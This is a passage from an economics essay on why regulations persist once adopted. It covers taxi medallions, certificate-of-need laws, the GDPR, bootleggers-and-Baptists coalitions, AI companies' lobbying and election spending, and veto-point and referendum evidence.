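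Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, applies similar reasoning to orders that American presidents issue without Congress, which a later president can cancel alone. In Foster's model, two opposed interest groups spend money to influence Congress and the president. If Congress does not pass a law, the president can act alone but can move policy only a limited distance. A new president and Congress, both hostile to the change, then take office, and the groups spend again. A group strong enough to win a law from a reluctant Congress is also strong enough to defend it later. A weaker group has to settle for an order, which its opponents will reverse unless the order itself has enriched the group enough to prevent this.

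Foster's example is cannabis, which federal law prohibits. In 2009 the Obama administration told prosecutors not to prioritise cases against medical users and suppliers. After Colorado and Washington State voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use, the Justice Department said it would mostly defer to the states. A legal industry grew, creating jobs and tax revenue, and pro-legalisation groups spent much more on lobbying. Microsoft began selling software that helped state governments track cannabis sales, so the looser rules created business for compliance suppliers too.

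In January 2018 President Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew the Obama-era instructions on marijuana enforcement. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, responded by holding up 20 Justice Department nominations over three months, until the administration promised to leave his state's marijuana industry alone. Two years after Sessions's decision, the department had not visibly resumed enforcement against businesses that complied with state law.

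The prohibition was still law and officials were again free to enforce it, but doing so had become politically difficult. This is only one case, and the industry's money does not fully explain it, because voters in Colorado and Washington had started the process themselves and public opinion was moving towards legalisation. Foster contrasts cannabis with the ban on federal funding for foreign organisations that promote abortion, which Republican presidents have imposed and Democratic ones have lifted since 1985. Neither side has gained enough from its turns in power to stop the other from reversing the policy.

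Investment can make either a restriction or its absence harder to reverse. If a government leaves an activity unrestricted for ten years, firms may build factories, workers may train and customers may come to rely on the product. They will then fight a new restriction harder than they would have at the start.

### Would AI auditors matter?

Companies and non-profits already test AI models for dangerous abilities, and accountancy firms offer to check whether clients' systems meet legal requirements. Published estimates of this market come mostly from market-research firms and tend to combine audits with software and general consulting, so they are a poor guide to how much income would disappear if a government repealed a restriction on frontier AI.

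Suppose a law makes ten AI developers each spend $20 million a year on outside audits. The auditors would take in $200 million a year. The two big tax companies spent $7 million on lobbying in the year Direct File ended, only 3.5% of that, so the auditors could afford a serious campaign. But repeal would save each developer $20 million a year, and ten developers can organise at least as easily as their auditors can. Coate and Morris's result depends on the people who bear the cost being too scattered to lobby, as taxpayers are, whereas AI developers are not scattered and are also the auditors' customers.

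Repealing an audit requirement may not hurt auditors much, either. Someone who can test whether an AI model would help to make a weapon could do similar work for an insurer, a bank or a developer that wanted the results for its own reasons. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, depends on donations, so repeal need not end its income. Auditors would depend more on the law if it required expensive laboratories or certificates that were useless for anything else.

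A moratorium, a halt that the government describes as temporary, would create a different constituency from a licensing system. With no new frontier models to approve, there would be less work for model auditors and more for people who track chips and inspect data centres. Some of the trackers' and inspectors' equipment and skills would have no other use. If the government employed them, they would be in much the same position as the inspectors in the courier office. If it hired contractors, those firms would have a reason to lobby for the halt to continue. The owners of idle data centres would be losing money and lobbying for it to end.

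An audit industry is unlikely to preserve a rule that the large developers want to remove. It would have more influence if some developers also wanted to keep the rule. A developer that had already spent money on passing its audits might want new rivals to have to pass them too.

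## Incumbents who value rules as barriers to entry

Firms sometimes fight a proposed rule and then defend it a few years later. Suppose a legislature is about to require every maker of heart monitors to build a testing laboratory for $10 million. A large maker expects the requirement to discourage newcomers and values that protection at $400,000 a year, or $8 million today at 5% interest. Before the vote, it stands to lose $2 million, so it lobbies against the rule. Once it has built the laboratory, repeal would take away the $8 million of protection without returning the $10 million, so it lobbies to keep the rule. The rule has become a barrier to entry, a cost that only newcomers must pay.

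### Raising rivals' costs

Incumbents can benefit from a rule even while paying to comply with it. Suppose compliance costs every firm $10 million a year, regardless of size. A firm with $1 billion in sales spends 1% of its sales on compliance, while a firm with $20 million in sales spends 50%. If each would otherwise make a profit of 10% of sales, the rule cuts the large firm's profit from $100 million to $90 million and turns the small firm's $2 million profit into an $8 million loss, so the small firm closes. If enough small firms close for the large one to raise its prices by 2% without losing business, it takes in another $20 million, and its profit is $10 million higher than before the rule.

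*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals. A predator gives up profit now in the hope of more later, and a large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim. Raising rivals' costs pays off immediately, even if the rivals stay in business. It can also be hard to reverse, which makes the threat more believable. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which might shut out rivals and cost the large firm almost nothing.

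In their model, one dominant firm sets the price, and many small firms go on producing until the last unit costs them as much as it sells for. If a rule raises the small firms' cost per unit, they sell less at any given price, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the price changes as follows:

price rise = rise in the small firms' marginal cost × s / (s + d)

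Here s is how many more units the small firms supply when the price rises by $1, and d is how many fewer units buyers purchase. If s is 300 and d is 100, a $4 rise in the small firms' costs raises the price by $3. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $3. It gains most when buyers find the product hard to give up, because d is then small.

The formula applies to costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the early theory focused on such costs. A flat annual cost of $10 million does not make the next unit more expensive to produce, so small firms that can afford it will sell as much as before. The large firm benefits only if some rivals close or stay out of the market.

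There is some evidence that this happens. The Cato Institute's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* reports that in industries with major clean-up problems, environmental rules reduced the number of plants and raised their average size. This shift towards large plants does not prove that their owners made more money. The R Street Institute warns that large AI developers could use safety rules against smaller rivals in the same way.

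### Why polluters might prefer a limit to a tax

In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of public choice, asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would rather tax it. They answered that polluters prefer limits and have the political means to get them.

Suppose 100 identical factories each sell 1,000 tonnes of dye at $100 a tonne, which just covers their costs, and pollution rises in step with output. The government wants to cut output by a fifth, and buyers will pay $120 a tonne for the smaller quantity. It can either limit each factory to 800 tonnes or tax dye at $40 a tonne. The tax cuts output by the same amount at first, because at 800 tonnes the next tonne costs about $80 to make.

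| Per factory | No rule | Limit of 800 tonnes | Tax of $40 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales revenue | $100,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Production cost | $100,000 | $82,000 | $82,000 |
| Tax | $0 | $0 | $32,000 |
| Profit or loss | $0 | $14,000 profit | $18,000 loss |

Factories lose money under the tax until enough of them close for the rest to break even. They do better under the limit than with no rule at all, because the government is in effect running a cartel for them by making every factory cut output and punishing any that cheat. The owners would then oppose both repealing the limit and replacing it with a tax. But a profit of $14,000 would attract new factories, so the owners also need the government to refuse permits to newcomers.

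Economists soon challenged parts of the article. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in a second model, in which two people use the same amount of a good but respond differently to its price. That error does not affect the dye example. Yohe, in a comment with the same title, questioned the article's starting point, economists' general preference for taxes, because research on regulation under uncertainty had shown that this preference was not entirely well founded. If limits are sometimes the better policy, the fact that governments often choose them is weak evidence that polluters got their way.

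### The transitional gains trap

Tullock (1975) also tried to explain why many schemes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. Suppose a city gives out a fixed number of taxi licences, and each adds $10,000 a year to its holder's income. At 5% interest, $200,000 in the bank also earns $10,000 a year, so a licence will sell for about $200,000. The first holder sells it and retires with the whole gain. The buyer earns only a normal 5% return on the purchase price, but would lose the $200,000 if the city repealed the scheme.

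Passengers still pay higher fares, although nobody now driving a taxi is getting rich from them. The drivers paid the market price for licences the city had created, so they have a strong reason to fight repeal and a grievance that many voters will find fair. Resistance does not weaken when licences are sold, because each buyer puts their own savings at risk.

The city could buy back every licence at $200,000 each. This might still be worth doing, because the restriction also prevents trips that passengers would have paid for, but taxpayers would have to pay the full amount at once. Whether owners deserve compensation is a separate question. The Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated?* describes a 1994 study of New York, where the right to lease out a taxi licence forever was worth $240,000 at 5% interest but licences sold for only $100,000. Those figures imply an income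 of $12,000 a year, or a 12% return on the purchase price. According to the article, buyers wanted the extra return to cover the risk of deregulation, so the low price had already compensated them for any later loss. Even so, owners who bought at a discount have just as much reason to resist repeal.

Politicians may also gain from the trap. *A Public Choice Analysis of Occupational Licensing* (Larkin, 2017) describes "rent extraction", in which legislators threaten a group's privileges to attract campaign contributions. They can repeat the threat as long as they never carry it out.

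### New York's taxi medallions

New York introduced taxi licences, called medallions, in 1937. They cost $10 each, according to the DC Office of the Chief Financial Officer, and their number stayed at 11,787 from the 1940s until 1996. When the city first auctioned new ones, they sold for $175,000 to $200,000. By about 2013 the price had reached $1.3 million, but after Uber and Lyft arrived, one medallion sold for $241,000 in March 2017, as CBS News reported in *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* The average price reached its low of $79,106 in May 2021, according to Daus in *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. By October 2025 the price was back up to about $115,000, according to AutoMarketplace (2025) in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*.

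The city had not repealed the medallion system, but passengers got around it by using their phones to book cars that did not need a medallion. Medallion owners had a great deal of money at stake and still could not prevent this. They needed the city to restrict a new service, which put them in a weaker position than opponents of repeal, who only need legislators to do nothing.

Ride-hailing caused only part of the collapse. The New York Times reporter Brian Rosenthal found that a few industry leaders had artificially inflated medallion prices for more than a decade. One driver who made about $30,000 a year unknowingly signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million. infonews.ca's *Panel says 'mission-driven' investors should help cabbies* reports that the city earned $855 million from medallion sales between 2002 and 2014, and that a pamphlet for a 2014 auction called medallions "Better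 than the Stock Market". According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Reports for 2021 & 2022*, a relief programme later secured $335 million of debt forgiveness on 1,705 medallions, or nearly $200,000 per medallion.

### Hospitals and certificates of need

American certificate-of-need laws are a useful test because much of their original rationale lapsed at a known time. These state laws require anyone who wants to open or expand a medical facility to convince officials that the public needs it. In the 1970s insurers and the government generally paid hospitals according to their costs, so hospitals had little reason not to buy unneeded beds and machines. A federal law signed in 1975 threatened to withhold money from states without a certificate programme, and within four years all but three had one. In 1983 Medicare, the federal insurance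 scheme for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed amount per diagnosis, and in 1986 Congress repealed the mandate. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?*, report that research up to the mid-1980s generally found competition between hospitals wasteful, while later research found that it made them more efficient.

Eleven states ended their programmes by 1990, though some later brought them back. *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026), from HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, counts 35 states and Washington, DC, with programmes now. Slivinski and Mitchell's *Certificate of Need* (2026) counts 39 states, partly because it includes some that require certificates only for ambulance services. New Hampshire was the last state to end its programme entirely, in 2016. South Carolina repealed most of its requirements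 in 2023, and in April 2026 Tennessee's legislature voted to end them for most acute care hospitals in 2030.

In most states with these laws, a hospital can object to a rival's application. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a study of Kentucky from January 2019 to May 2023. Officials rejected 57% of the opposed applications that went through formal review and 16% of the unopposed ones. Opposed applications also took an average of 10.2 months to decide, compared with 5.4 months for unopposed ones. Hospitals choose which applications to fight, so objections may not account for the whole difference.

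Changes in state law provide better evidence. Stratmann, Bjoerkheim and Koopman (2025), in *The causal effect of repealing Certificate-of-Need laws for ambulatory surgical centers*, studied clinics that perform surgery without an overnight stay. Six states stopped requiring certificates for these clinics between 1991 and 2019. The study followed states over time to separate the effect of repeal from lasting differences between them. Repeal raised the number of clinics per person by 44–47% statewide and by 92–112% in rural areas. The study found no evidence that rural hospitals closed as a result, but Courtemanche and Garuccio calculate that its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a doubling of closures.

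The laws therefore keep rivals out, but it is less clear that hospitals make more money as a result. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose review the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, found little evidence of higher prices or profits. In their own rough comparison for 2024, hospitals had an average operating margin of 5.1% in states with the laws and 5.9% in states without them. They suggest that the laws also stop hospitals from expanding, and that hospitals cannot simply raise prices because they must negotiate with insurers and accept government-set rates.

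Hospitals have nevertheless traditionally supported the laws. One possible reason is that they spend the extra income on care that loses money. John Lewin, an adviser to Hawaii's governor, told legislators that the state's non-profit hospitals rely on surgery to pay for unprofitable services and uncompensated care. If he is right, the laws now serve a second public purpose, and a legislator could want to keep them without caring about hospitals' profits. Their long survival is therefore weaker evidence of entrenchment than it appears, although a legislature could pay for such care directly.

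Tennessee's hospitals did not unite to defend the law. In 2024 the state hospital association warned that drastic changes to it would close hospitals, but in 2026 the association took a neutral position. HCA Healthcare, a hospital company based in Nashville, campaigned for repeal. The federal government had also made part of a $50 billion rural health fund depend on state policies such as loosening these laws, and 17 states had promised reforms when they applied. Tennessee acted about forty years after the original rationale had largely gone, when money was available for reform and the industry was divided.

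### Web technology after the GDPR

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, provides a test from a very different industry, the vendors that websites use to place advertisements, host videos and count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after enforcement began in May, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most.

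Besides imposing fixed compliance costs, privacy rules may favor large vendors because a website takes a legal risk when it shares visitors' data with a careless vendor. The website may therefore prefer a large vendor that it expects to follow the rules. Large vendors can gain from this caution without lobbying for the law.

By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. The effect lasted longer in advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. Websites may have gone back to smaller vendors because they no longer feared punishment, as regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none in this industry until late 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean group of unaffected websites to compare, so their figures for the first week are more reliable than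 those for the end of the year.

Studies of other online markets give mixed results. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared tracking companies in mobile apps in 2017 and 2020, using an index that equals 1 when one company has the whole market. The index rose from 0.112 to 0.115, but fell from 0.071 to 0.067 when the calculation gave more weight to popular apps. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that small websites were especially vulnerable to losing traffic, though the losses did not shrink steadily as websites got larger. Overall, the evidence suggests that the GDPR helped large vendors at first, but only advertising shows a sign of a lasting advantage.

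### Incumbents who keep fighting

Many incumbents oppose a rule when legislators propose it and still oppose it twenty years later. If economists explained both support and opposition as self-interest after the fact, the theory would fit any behaviour. The theory is useful only if it can identify in advance which rules create rents.

Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, an incumbent gains from a rule if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost does. It will not gain if customers can easily switch to an unregulated substitute or to a foreign supplier that does not have to comply. It also will not gain if the rule adds the same cost to every unit and anyone may enter the market on the same terms, because newcomers will keep the price down to the new level of costs. If the law exempts small firms, large incumbents bear a cost that their smaller rivals do not. A rule also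 does little to protect incumbents in a market that nobody was planning to enter.

A rule that keeps newcomers out can do an incumbent more harm than good if it also keeps the incumbent from growing. This may be why HCA wants to end certificate-of-need laws. HCA owns hospitals in many states, so a law that protects it in one town can keep it from building in another, where it would be the newcomer.

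## Alliances of campaigners and firms behind safety rules

The American economist Bruce Yandle built a theory of regulation around pairs of groups that want the same rule for different reasons. For example, a hospital that wants to keep a rival out of town will talk to a legislative committee about patients instead of admitting its motive, and its case will be stronger if a patients' group has asked for the same thing.

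In 1976 Yandle joined a White House council that reviewed the costs of proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, he recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared he would get the rules scrapped.

### The Sunday closing law

Yandle named his theory after the supporters of laws that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the laws too because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

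According to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the Baptists supply a reason that politicians can repeat to voters. They also watch for bars that open illegally, which helps the bootleggers, who cannot easily report them to the police. The bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Yandle thinks that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone, and that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it.

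The two sides do not want exactly the same thing. A Baptist might also support a ban on drinking at home on Sundays, but a bootlegger would not, because it would hurt his sales. Yandle therefore looks for the firms' influence in the details of a rule, such as stricter standards for new factories than for existing ones.

The alliance can also defend an old restriction. In 2014 Arkansas voters rejected a measure to allow alcohol sales throughout the state. Liquor stores in counties that already allowed sales had joined church leaders in opposing it, since new stores in the dry counties would have taken some of their customers.

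The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory differs from regulatory capture because bootleggers don't need influence over the officials who enforce Sunday closing laws, as long as the officials enforce them. It also differs from an ordinary political bargain, in which each group supports a law it cares little about. For example, rural legislators might vote for food aid in return for urban legislators' votes for farm subsidies. Baptists and bootleggers want the same law, so they have nothing to trade and never need to meet.

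These alliances can form even when everyone acts in good faith. The R Street Institute, which applies the theory to AI safety rules, accepts that people in an industry may share the campaigners' worries. The campaigners may also be right about the danger.

### When the moral reason lapses

Firms that profit from a rule can keep it in place without a moral argument if few voters have heard of it. They need one when someone influential attacks the rule in public.

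The American subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, shows how firms might find a new public-interest justification for a policy when the old one weakens. Congress introduced the subsidy in 1978, when the main worry was dependence on imported oil. By the late 1990s oil was cheap, and members of Congress from oil-producing states were trying to end the subsidy, then worth 5.4 cents a gallon. In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. According to the economist Bruce Yandle, the National Corn Growers Association then began using global warming to defend ethanol, and on Earth Day 1998 it joined another trade group in promoting the fuel as good for the climate. The agriculture secretary and a senior environmental official made the same argument, and the subsidy survived.

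Yandle credits the climate argument with saving the subsidy, but he does not show that it changed any votes, and legislators from corn-growing states had reason to support the subsidy anyway. A subsidy is also easier to attack than a restriction because its cost appears in the government's budget. But if Yandle is right, the growers needed a new argument more than new allies. He names no environmental group that helped them. The growers made the moral case themselves, and officials repeated it.

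Congress let the subsidy expire at the end of 2011. By then a 2007 law required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of renewable fuel, so the growers still had a guaranteed market.

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's account of working under several administrations, reports that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A firm that wants to keep a rule in place for decades may therefore have to change its argument several times.

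Yandle's 1983 article also lists what can weaken the demand for a rule: new technology, population movements, changes in costs, and new information about whether the rule is worth having. The first three can make a rule a burden to the firms it used to protect. AT&T's telephone monopoly, for example, came with restrictions that kept the company out of new markets its own inventions had helped to create. New information is the factor most like the loss of a rule's original justification, but Yandle cites it in only one of his examples of successful reform, the airlines, and there alongside several other causes. His examples therefore suggest that a rule is more likely to fall because the bootleggers stop wanting it than because the Baptists do.

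### Could the theory be wrong?

The main reason to distrust the theory is that examples are so easy to find. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a bootlegger will probably find one. Yandle wrote in 1999, as a point in the theory's favour, that once people understand it, examples "seem to come out of the woodwork".

In one of Yandle's own examples, courts and regulators closed more than 5 million acres of federal forest to loggers in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, and its profit for one quarter rose 81% from a year earlier, to $86.6 million. This shows that Weyerhaeuser gained from the rule, but not that it helped bring it about. Yandle also cites a newspaper report that the company paid biologists to look for owl habitat on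 land it didn't own, which is slightly better evidence of its involvement.

To test the theory properly, researchers would have to identify the firms likely to profit from a rule before the vote, then check whether those firms lobbied for it. Evidence that firms backed versions of a rule that earned them nothing as readily as versions that made them money would count against the theory. Yandle's claim that rules last longer when both campaigners and firms support them would fail if such rules ended as often as rules that only campaigners had wanted. Economists have used the theory to interpret cases far more often than they have tested it in this way.

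### What AI companies have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to regulate AI. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, as Understanding AI reported in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also argued for licences. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied his bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to the episode. On this account, Altman acted as the Baptist when he warned of the danger, and the bootlegger's reward would be a sheltered market in which OpenAI helped to write the standards for everyone else. Yandle allowed that the motive might be altruistic.

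A month later, Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 the company told officials that general-purpose systems should not count as "high-risk", according to Mezha's (2023) summary of the documents. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* adds that some of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the text the European Parliament approved.

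OpenAI could consistently want licences for the most powerful future models and light rules for everything else. A company that wanted to burden future rivals but not its current products would also ask for both. However, OpenAI later moved away from licensing altogether. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged legislators to keep doing what had worked and not "make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023.

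OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes more regulation than Altman did in 2025 but less government power than he did in 2023. A federal centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit, and the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

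OpenAI wrote that such a law should not lock in "today's industry structure". Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, replied that the audits and evaluations would still be a "tollbooth" for a startup trying to reach the frontier. How much the startup would pay depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who bears the cost, and the blueprint specifies neither.

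Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants stricter rules. In July 2026 it called for governments to have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic 2026). This power could become a strong barrier to entry, since a newcomer would have less experience of satisfying the officials who held it. The two companies therefore disagree about the part of the law that could do most to protect both from new competitors.

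The AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, were more worried about weak rules than about strict ones. The 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, were with experts from government, universities and think tanks, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, for example when companies persuade officials that regulation would hand victory to China, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13. Most interviewees feared that the industry would secure weak regulation or none, though most also thought that it had not yet captured American AI policy.

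Only three interviewees discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said developers were not seeking such protection because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that has since weakened. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. This objection is stronger, because the audits in the earlier example, at $20 million a year, would add only 2% to that cost. They would matter more to a newcomer that had found a much cheaper way to train.

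The study is small, and it recorded opinions before governments had begun to enforce rules on general-purpose AI. Experts who saw companies fighting regulation in 2024 could not yet know whether the same companies would defend it after paying to comply.

### Election money

The industry's political spending in 2026 also went to both sides. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

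Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, on condition that none of it is used to influence elections. The gift may still help the network's campaigns by freeing other donors' money for them. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million.

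OpenAI is difficult to treat as a single interest. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that it had given nothing to super PACs and that the Brockmans' support was personal. Transformer objected, in *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the Leading the Future network. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC created partly to oppose that network, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

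The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, while Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future does not fit the theory that incumbents use strict rules to protect themselves from competition. Venture capitalists have good reason to oppose barriers to entry because they make money from new companies, but Brockman helps run one of the largest incumbents. Anthropic fits the theory better, because it sells frontier models and funds campaigners who want to regulate them. Its donations are not evidence of whether it acts from conviction or for advantage, since either motive would lead it to give. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic backs rules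 that cost it more than they cost its rivals, and whether it would give up a profitable rule once the danger had passed.

### The coalition for a pause

Campaigners for a moratorium on AI development, usually called a pause, have allies with very different reasons. Leicht described this coalition in *Press Play To Continue* in March 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Some supporters feared for jobs or the environment, and others distrusted technology companies' wealth and political connections. Leicht, who opposes a pause, thinks nearly all these concerns have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them than catastrophic risk does, so safety campaigners would not control the details of any law that passed. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November,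 which supports Leicht's view that opposition to AI extends well beyond people worried about catastrophe.

Leicht writes about passing a pause, but his account also bears on repeal. Suppose that during a pause researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI. Safety campaigners would have what they wanted, but a union worried about jobs would still be worried, perhaps more so, because employers would trust a controllable system with more of the union members' work. People who object to a data centre's use of water and electricity would also have no reason to change their minds.

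These groups would be defending the pause for their original reasons, so its survival alone would not show that it was entrenched. But anyone who had supported it only for safety, and expected it to end once AI became safe, would find it very hard to remove.

Some firms might join campaigners in defending a ban on new data centres. The ban would limit supply, so owners of existing centres could charge more, unless a halt to AI training left many of their machines idle.

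Much of this coalition had already worked together against federal plans to override state AI laws. Leicht thinks it held together then because people with different aims can easily agree to stop a bill, whereas writing a moratorium would force them to settle the details. A coalition that had barely agreed on a moratorium could therefore find it much easier to stop a repeal bill.

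## Rules that persist without defenders

The explanations so far all assume that somebody wants the rule to stay, whether an official, a supplier, an incumbent or a campaigner. The main rival explanation is that changing any law takes work and agreement, and most people are busy with something else, so a rule might last for decades with few defenders or none. If so, a rule's age is weak evidence that anybody profits from it.

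### Veto points

A veto point is a person or body that can stop a change in the law by withholding consent. An American federal statute normally needs the consent of three: the House, the Senate and the president.

Suppose the strictness of a rule runs from 0 (no rule) to 100 (a total ban). The House would like 10, the Senate 40 and the president 65, and each prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal. If the rule is now at 50, it will stay there, because the president would refuse to loosen it and the House would refuse to tighten it. The same is true of any rule between 10 and 65. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel called such a range the gridlock interval.

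A rule at 80, perhaps adopted after a disaster, lies outside the range, and all three would like it looser, but they will not repeal it. If the House writes the bill and the others can only accept or refuse, it can get 51, because the president is 14 away from 51 and 15 away from 80. A bill for 49 would fail because the president is 16 away from it. The rule drops to 51 and stays there. If voters elect a president who wants 20, the range shrinks to between 10 and 40, and the House can get the rule down to 30 even though no one has learned anything new about the danger.

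Only the bodies with the most extreme positions affect the outcome. A fourth body that wanted 30 would change nothing, while one that wanted 90 would have fully protected the original rule. Veto points obstruct new rules as much as they obstruct repeals, so a country with many of them should be slow to do both.

Veto points, like a constitutional supermajority requirement, do not entrench a rule by themselves. If the House, the Senate and the president all came to want the rule repealed, they could repeal it. But one reluctant participant is enough to keep it, and that participant may have no stake in the rule beyond disliking the alternative.

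### Voters who would gain and still vote no

A majority can also reject a repeal that would benefit a majority if some voters do not know how it would affect them personally. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that this can happen even when voters are rational, forward-looking and risk-neutral, and know exactly how repeal would affect the country as a whole.

Suppose 100 people vote on repealing a rule. Forty know that they will each gain 1. Of the other sixty, twenty will gain 1 and forty will lose 1. Everybody knows these totals, but none of the sixty knows which group they will end up in. Each of them therefore expects

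(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −1/3

and votes no. Repeal loses by 60 to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it and the 100 together would have been 20 better off. Had the sixty known their own futures, twenty of them would have changed sides and repeal would have won by 60 to 40.

Uncertainty can also help a repeal to pass. Suppose only ten of 100 voters are sure to gain. Of the other ninety, twenty will gain 9 each and seventy will lose 2 each, so each of the ninety expects to gain about 0.44 and all 100 vote yes. The seventy then discover that they are worse off, and at the next vote they can bring the rule back. If a repeal fails, however, nobody finds out who would have gained, so the sixty in the earlier example will vote no every time. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore think that uncertainty favours whatever is already in force.

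One possible remedy is for the winners to compensate the losers. In the first example, each of the sixty winners could pay two thirds of their gain into a fund, which would fully cover the losses of the other forty and leave each winner with a third of their gain. But after repeal, the winners would know who they are and, as a majority, could vote to stop paying. The sixty uncertain voters can foresee this. Repealing the rule in one region first might work better, since it would show voters elsewhere what sort of person gains.

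Fernandez and Rodrik were trying to explain why business became the firmest supporter of trade reforms it had once opposed. Governments in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opened their economies against the wishes of business. All of these governments were authoritarian, so they could push through a reform that would have lost a vote. The pattern fits the model, but a simpler explanation also fits, which is that firms adapted to the new policy and then had something to lose if it ended.

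A 2004 comment on their article, also called *Resistance to Reform*, includes that simpler story in its objection. It uses the same trade model to show that reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit, and that those who move will vote to keep the reform. In the second example, if 25 of the 70 losers found work in the trades that had gained, the vote to restore the rule would fail by 55 to 45. According to the comment, uncertainty matters but need not favour the existing rule.

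The argument is most convincing for restrictions that affect what large numbers of people do for a living, such as tariffs. It is less useful for explaining a narrow rule about courier licences, because nearly everybody can tell whether they would gain or lose from repeal. It also does not imply a bias towards regulation in particular, because the same uncertainty about who would gain or lose would have counted against adopting the rule.

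### Eight hundred close votes

The number of old laws doesn't show how much inertia matters, because popular measures are more likely both to pass and to survive. A law may have lasted a century because people wanted it throughout that time. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem by studying only close votes.

Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 US state policies that went to referendums from 1900 onwards and came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that gets 50.4% of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49.6%, but only the first becomes law. If the measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed are otherwise alike, any difference between them decades later is an effect of passing. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design. He then traced each policy through the statutes to see whether it, or some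 version of it, was in force in later years.

According to the abstract of a 2023 paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually became law did so in the first few decades, and the gap hardly narrowed after that.

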